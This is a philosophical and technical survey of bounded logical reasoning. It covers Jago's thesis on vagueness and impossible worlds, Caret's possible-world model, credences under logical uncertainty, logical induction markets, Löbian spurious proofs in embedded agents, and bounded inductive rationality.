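Caret shows that Jago's thesis about vagueness doesn't require impossible worlds. In Caret's models every world is possible, and each sentence has both a coarse content, which is the set of worlds where it is true, and a fine content. Fine content is basic in the model, so logically equivalent sentences can differ in it. Each world has a list of the fine contents that the agent knows there, and a group of alternative worlds called its sphere. A claim is determinate at a world if it is true throughout that world's sphere.

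Indeterminate closure then becomes a condition on the lists. For every trivial inference, if the premises are on the agent's list in every world of a sphere, the conclusion must be on her list in at least one of those worlds.

Caret's model is simpler than Jago's construction, but its condition just restates Jago's thesis, so the model doesn't explain why knowledge behaves this way. It is meant to separate the logic of the thesis from any view about what worlds are.

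Caret also gives axioms, which Jago hadn't done, and proves that they are complete, meaning that they yield every valid inference of the logic. Each threshold n has its own logic. Besides the usual principles for "if", "not", "knows" and "determinately", each logic has an axiom stating Jago's thesis for every inference that counts as trivial at n.

The printed list of axioms needs two small repairs before the completeness proof works. Caret's language includes ⊥, a sentence that is always false, but no axiom mentions it, so "not ⊥" is valid but has no proof. The axiom △A → ¬△¬△A already follows from the principle that whatever is determinate is true, and it can't supply the principle the models require, that if A is not determinately false, then this fact is itself determinate. Adding "not ⊥" and this last principle as axioms closes the gaps.

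### What makes a step trivial?

Caret ranks an inference by the number of lines in its shortest derivation, using a system with three kinds of axiom and modus ponens as its only real rule of inference. Modus ponens takes 3 lines, two for the premises and one for the conclusion. Transitivity, which leads from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C", takes 7. These numbers are close to Jago's, but others are not. In the table, "A and B" abbreviates "not (if A then not B)", the usual definition in Caret's system.

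| Inference | Nodes in Jago's system | Lines in Caret's |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B", so A | 2 | at least 6 |
| Modus ponens | 3 | 3 |
| Transitivity of "if" | 6 | 7 |
| (A→(B→C)) → ((A→B)→(A→C)), from no premises | 10 | 1 |

The two systems disagree about the order as well as the numbers. Taking one half of a conjunction is easier than modus ponens for Jago and harder for Caret. The last formula takes one line in Caret's system because it is an axiom there, but few people would find it as obvious as modus ponens. A vague threshold can't resolve this disagreement, because moving the threshold changes how far down a list triviality extends without settling which list is right.

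Caret accepts that the choice of basic rules fixes the ranking, and leaves open which rules people use. Jago is better placed to answer that question, because his rules correspond to the meanings of the logical words, and his ranking looks more natural here. But a rule can express a word's meaning without being easy for a particular person to apply. Neither count includes the length of the sentences, either. In Jago's system "if A then A" takes 2 nodes for every A, so at any threshold of 2 or more, nobody is determinately ignorant of it, even if A is too long for anyone to read.

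In *Content, the Possible and the Impossible*, a discussion of Jago's 2014 book *The Impossible*, Felappi points out that a rational person who learns that grass is green should also conclude that it is coloured. None of Jago's rules yields this conclusion, because it depends on the meanings of "green" and "coloured" rather than on logical words. Felappi regards the problem as minor and suggests adding such connections as further rules, following Rudolf Carnap. But the ranks would then depend on which connections are added. If one rule leads from "crimson" to "red" and another from "red" to "coloured", going from "crimson" to "coloured" takes two steps, unless a further rule connects them directly.

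### The cost of fine distinctions

Impossible worlds let an agent know one logical truth without knowing another, but they also give different contents to sentences that seem to say the same thing. Jago's model has a scenario where only "it is windy and snowing" is true. "It is snowing and windy" is not true there, so the two sentences differ in content. The same argument applies to almost any two sentences, except blatantly contradictory ones, which are true in no scenario.

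Swapping the halves of a conjunction takes 4 nodes, so at a threshold of 3 an agent could determinately know that it is windy and snowing while determinately failing to know that it is snowing and windy. A higher threshold prevents this, but the two sentences still have different contents. Contents this fine-grained are almost a copy of the sentences. Jago's worlds therefore lose part of the appeal of possible worlds, which was that they described the information two differently worded sentences have in common.

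Felappi also finds Jago's contents too coarse in one respect. Jago holds that an identity statement with the same name on both sides can't tell anyone anything new. But someone who believes there were two Romans called Cicero may be surprised to learn that Cicero is Cicero, meaning that there was only one. Felappi argues that replacing the name with a description doesn't help, because that person might also be wrong about how many things fit the description.

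Felappi also questions whether knowing consists in ruling out worlds. When Newton explained the tides by gravity, he created a new idea rather than selecting one from possibilities he already had. And a person can learn that someone's name is Suzy without thinking of any other name to reject. Jago could answer that people rule out possibilities without being aware of them. Felappi replies that knowing then looks like a disposition to behave in certain ways, and it is no longer obvious why it needs a content made of worlds. Kipper and colleagues accept that belief is a disposition but still use worlds to explain what it is to act on a piece of information. Roughly, it is to avoid any option that another option would beat in some of the worlds where the information is true and at least equal in the rest of those worlds.

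## Reasoners who must bet and act under logical uncertainty

Jago's model sorts what an agent might know into clear knowledge, clear ignorance and borderline cases, but someone who has to place a bet needs more than these categories. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a choice between a bet that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1, and nothing if it is 0, and a certain payment of 0.6. Calculating the digit is almost certainly infeasible, so everyone is clearly ignorant of it. Yet it seems sensible to take the 0.6, and to bet on the digit if the certain payment drops to 0.4. To explain this, a theory needs degrees of belief, or credences. A credence of one half that the digit is 1 makes the bet worth 0.5, which is less than 0.6 but more than 0.4.

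### How the probability axioms bring omniscience back

Bayesian decision theory requires credences to obey the axioms of probability, so every logical truth must have probability 1, and a sentence's consequences must each have at least as much credence as the sentence itself. The axioms of arithmetic and the definition of π entail the value of every digit of π. Someone certain of them must therefore be certain of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, and the theory's only advice to her is to bet that the digit is 1 if it is 1.

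Elga and Rayo give an example where this advice is plainly wrong. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic puzzle by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. He should obviously look. But the standard theory treats him as already certain of the answer, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

The usual argument for the axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose. A bookie who knew the digit could certainly profit from someone whose credence was one half. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a fairer test, in which the bookie knows no more and reasons no better than the bettor. Under this test, an agent's credence in B must be at least as high as her credence in A if she can tell that A cannot be true without B. Hacking set no minimum for what she must be able to tell,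 because he thought that even closure under modus ponens led back towards omniscience. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring (2020) object that his theory therefore allows agents with no logical competence at all.

Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal restricts the language to sentences that matter to the problem. It treats "A entails B" as a simple sentence with its own credence, so an agent can be unsure whether the axioms entail that the digit is 1. But her credences must still respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and even a small language contains tautologies too complicated for anyone to recognise.

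Elga and Rayo show that Jago's dilemma also applies to credences. If credence never drops across an obvious entailment, it never drops across a proof made of obvious steps, however long the proof.

Credences allow a compromise that all-or-nothing knowledge does not. The rule could let credence drop by up to one percentage point at each obvious step. Someone certain of the premises would have to be at least 99 percent confident of a conclusion one step away, but could have any credence in a conclusion a hundred steps away. She would be open to a small loss, because an alert bookie could sell her a bet on A and buy a bet on B from her for a penny less.

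### Probabilities over impossible worlds

Jago's worlds suggest another approach. Each accessible world gets a probability, and the agent's credence in a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. She can then split her credence equally between worlds where the digit is 1 and worlds where it is 0, even though one of these groups contains only impossible worlds.

Elliott (2019), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, argues that modelling degrees of belief with impossible worlds gives agents degrees of belief in sets of worlds that no sentence expresses. A probability function that applies to a set of worlds normally also applies to its complement, the set of all the other worlds. In the standard model, "not A" expresses the complement of the A-worlds because it is true at exactly the worlds where A isn't. This fails with impossible worlds. For instance, one of Jago's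 partial worlds leaves every sentence unsettled. It belongs to the complement of the A-worlds, whatever A is, but no sentence is true there, so no sentence expresses that complement. There are therefore at least as many inexpressible sets as expressible ones, and the agent has a degree of belief in each. Elliott thinks this is implausible if people can generally express what they believe. Restricting which worlds are allowed would solve the problem, but it would make agents nearly infallible again.

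If a defender treats the inexpressible sets as a mere formal device and counts only the probabilities of sentences as credences, the axioms hardly constrain credences. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that it is sunny and windy but only 40 percent confident that it is sunny. A modeller can represent this by giving probability 0.4 to a world where both sentences are true, 0.5 to a world where the conjunction is true and "it is sunny" is unsettled, and 0.1 to a world where both are false. Jago's threshold permits the second world because the unsettled sentence creates no contradiction.

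Jago's treatment of knowledge suggests treating her credence in a sentence as indeterminate between the probability that it is true and the probability that it is not false. In the example, her credence that it is sunny then lies between 0.4 and 0.9. If B is a trivial consequence of A, no scenario makes A true and B false, so the probability that B is not false is at least the probability that A is true. Her credence in B is therefore never determinately lower than her credence in A. But a range as wide as the one in the example often doesn't settle which bet she should take.

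Schwarz (2026) doubts that impossible worlds describe anything the agent has in mind. Suppose the chess player who overlooked a checkmate gave some credence to an impossible situation in which her move was safe. Schwarz finds no description of that situation plausible, whether it is that her opponent couldn't move the bishop, that the bishop's move was no threat, or something else. A partial world can leave these details open, but then it represents little more than her acceptance of the sentence "this move is safe", and doesn't explain why she accepted it.

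### Credences that change with thought

Skipper and Bjerring extend their step-counting model of belief to credences. The model doesn't require an agent to be confident of any tautology, however obvious. But if B follows from A within n steps, and her credence in A is x, then n steps of reasoning can bring her credence in B to at least x. Someone who is 70 percent confident of rain can become at least 70 percent confident of rain or snow in one step.

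The model doesn't fully capture how a reasoner learns that something is false. As in the model of belief, reasoning only adds sentences to the impossible worlds, so her credences can rise but never fall. Suppose half her probability is on worlds where the digit is 1, and a calculation then shows that it is 0. Her credence in 0 can rise to 1, but her credence in 1 stays at one half, because "the digit is 1" is still true in the worlds where it was true before. The model needs a further step in which she discards worlds once she finds contradictions in them.

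The model also leaves open which inferences she ought to make, as Berto and Jago objected in 2019. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory need not settle this, since anyone who drew every inference she could would fill her mind with trivialities. But a person with a deadline still has to decide whether to keep thinking.

Elga and Rayo apply expected utility to that decision too. Their agent has a table of credence functions, one for each kind of choice situation. A person doing a crossword may fail to fill four blanks before "MT", although she would agree at once that "dreamt" is an English word. She is confident that there is such a word in the row of her table that applies when "dreamt" has come to mind, but not in another row. She acts on the row for her current situation, and obvious logical information becomes available in batches as her attention shifts.

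Each row still obeys the probability axioms over possible worlds, so uncertainty about the digit has to be uncertainty about whether a sentence such as "the digit is 1" expresses a truth. Bjerring and Tang's objection to divided minds applies within each row. None of these three repairs explains why one half is a better credence for the digit than 0.9.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) does explain it, by treating credences as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of one half. Each day, a slow theorem prover may add to its list of proved sentences, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell.

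A trader here is a trading strategy whose running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. Each assignment of truth values that fits the sentences proved so far and respects "and", "or" and "not" gives the trader's holdings a value. The trader exploits the market if, across all these assignments and over time, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. For example, suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. Its possible loss stops growing on the day the sentence is proved, and after that it gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

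This resembles Hacking's idea of a bookie with limited abilities, but here the reasoner must withstand every efficient trader, including those who try to exploit errors she has missed.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion. They require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. Otherwise there would be no stable price for a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or above, where it is false. If their orders change gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which they do neither. The algorithm lists all the efficient traders, combines them into one big trader that includes more of them each day, and sets prices that keep the big trader from profiting without limit.

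In the π result, the question on day n is whether the 2ⁿth binary digit of π is 1. Assume that no efficient strategy, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out days on which the answer is "yes" more or less than half the time. Then the price on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If it stayed near 60 cents, a trader could sell a share each day and pay out on about half of them, gaining an average of about 10 cents a share. The trader could also limit its possible losses by keeping its bets small. The prover eventually settles each digit, and the theorem describes reasonable credences until then. The theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that the digits look random to the traders.

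The market can also learn patterns faster than the prover can prove them. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the market learns to assign a high probability to this for each new input, long before anyone could finish running the program on that input.

All these guarantees concern the long run. The theorem gives no information about the price on day 332, when the question is about a digit close to the 10¹⁰⁰th. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited gains in finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, since it uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for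 a given task.

### Does the market commit clear oversights?

On any given day, the algorithm gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" is priced at 99 cents. For every sentence B, "1 + 1 = 2 or B" follows trivially, but all except finitely many of these disjunctions are priced at zero. Anyone can find an example in the price list. This looks like a determinate epistemic oversight, which Jago says a rational agent never commits.

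Cases of this kind concern a different notion from Jago's. Garrabrant and colleagues record what a reasoner has written down so far, to separate it from what she could still work out. A sentence may have a price of zero only because she hasn't reached it yet. Her explicit beliefs then have a gap, but Jago's thesis concerns what she would say if asked.

A case where she has considered both sentences is harder to explain away. Suppose she prices "A and B" at 99 cents and A at 20 cents. If asked, she would be confident of the conjunction and doubtful of A. This is a clear lapse by Jago's own test, but the market criterion permits it on any particular day. Jago can reply that she is not rational on that day, and most people would agree. He expects an agent to be rational at each moment, whereas the criterion applies to her whole history and allows any finite number of blunders.

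Over time the two standards come closer together. For any list of trivial entailments that a computer can generate efficiently, the market eventually prices no conclusion noticeably below its premise. The word "sure" is vague, so there is a zone of prices at which it is unclear whether the reasoner is sure. Once any gap between the two prices is narrower than that zone, the reasoner is never clearly sure of the premise while clearly not sure of the conclusion. Jago's pattern therefore appears late in each list, although for being sure rather than for knowing.

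### An agent that can prove what it will do

In the bets on π, the payoffs don't depend on how the reasoner thinks. But an embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its own choice is one of the facts it may try to predict. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can go wrong even in a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

Their agent is a program with access to its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes $5 it gets x, and if it takes $10 it gets y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of one where x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

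1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can itself prove this.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, P is true", it can prove P.
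5. So P has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true, but its reason for leaving the $10 is a sentence that is true only because the agent leaves the $10. Agents with limited reasoning can make this mistake too, since this one searches for proofs for only a limited time.

Probabilities don't solve the problem either. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any outcome given that it does is 0/0, which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the probability defined but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect turning right to end in disaster, so it will always turn left, even if the right-hand path is better. Forcing the agent to try each action at random gives it evidence, but only about the effects of random actions, which can differ from the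 effects of a policy. For example, an employer might overlook a security guard's one random theft but wouldn't hire a guard whose known policy is to steal.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes another repair, in which an agent that proves it will take a given action does something else. If its proof system is sound, the agent will never find such a proof, because acting differently would make the conclusion false. This blocks the spurious argument but doesn't show what would happen if the agent took the $10.

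Worlds that are impossible but not blatantly so look useful here. The agent needs to consider a world where it takes the $10, even if its code entails that it won't. Such a world can be a scenario if the contradiction is deep enough, so the agent has something to evaluate instead of 0/0. The threshold can also exclude misleading worlds, such as one where the agent takes the $10 and gets $0, although anyone who takes the $10 gets $10 and nobody gets both amounts. By Jago's count, the proof that this world is contradictory has only 6 nodes, so no such world is a scenario at any threshold of 6 or more.

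This works only because the surroundings are so simple. Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short, and that they don't get much longer when the surroundings become harder to predict. If the agent can prove in a few steps that it will take the $5, the threshold excludes every world where it takes the $10, and the agent has no alternative to compare. If the surroundings are complicated, the contradictions in worlds where the $10 bill is worthless may be hard enough to derive that those worlds count as scenarios. The agent can't tell from a world's rank what else would be different if it acted differently.

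### Judging actions by their results

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In one of their examples, an agent can take a sure payment of one half or choose a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's program takes the sure payment, and nothing if it chooses the box. A logically omniscient agent contradicts itself here, because if it knows it will take the payment, the box is worth more, and if it knows it will choose the box, the payment is worth more. Oesterheld and colleagues add that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities also fails unless the agent randomises, and they don't think rationality should require randomising.

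Their agent faces a long series of choices. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward. They compare it with hypotheses, which are efficiently computable rules that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall in these tests grows without limit.

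Suppose the agent can bet on the 2ᵗth digit of π on day t or take a sure payment. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly that amount. Because this promise is always kept, the agent's estimate must eventually be at least the payment. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than one half. If the agent can't predict the digits, betting on them earns more than this hypothesis promised, so the estimate must also approach one half or more. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn the larger of the two amounts on average. On all but a vanishing fraction of days, it must therefore bet on the digit when the payment is below one half and take the payment when it is above.

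The same reasoning applies to the $10 bill if the agent faces that choice repeatedly. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" is right whenever the agent tests it, so the agent learns to take the $10 almost every time. It can't use a proof about its own behaviour to reject this hypothesis, because only failed tests justify rejection.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, and small allowances let them bid again later. Running the auction takes slightly more computing time than running the hypotheses.

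As with logical induction, the agent may do badly for any finite number of rounds, so the theory provides no guidance for someone who will face the bet on π only once. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any problem a reasoner might meet.
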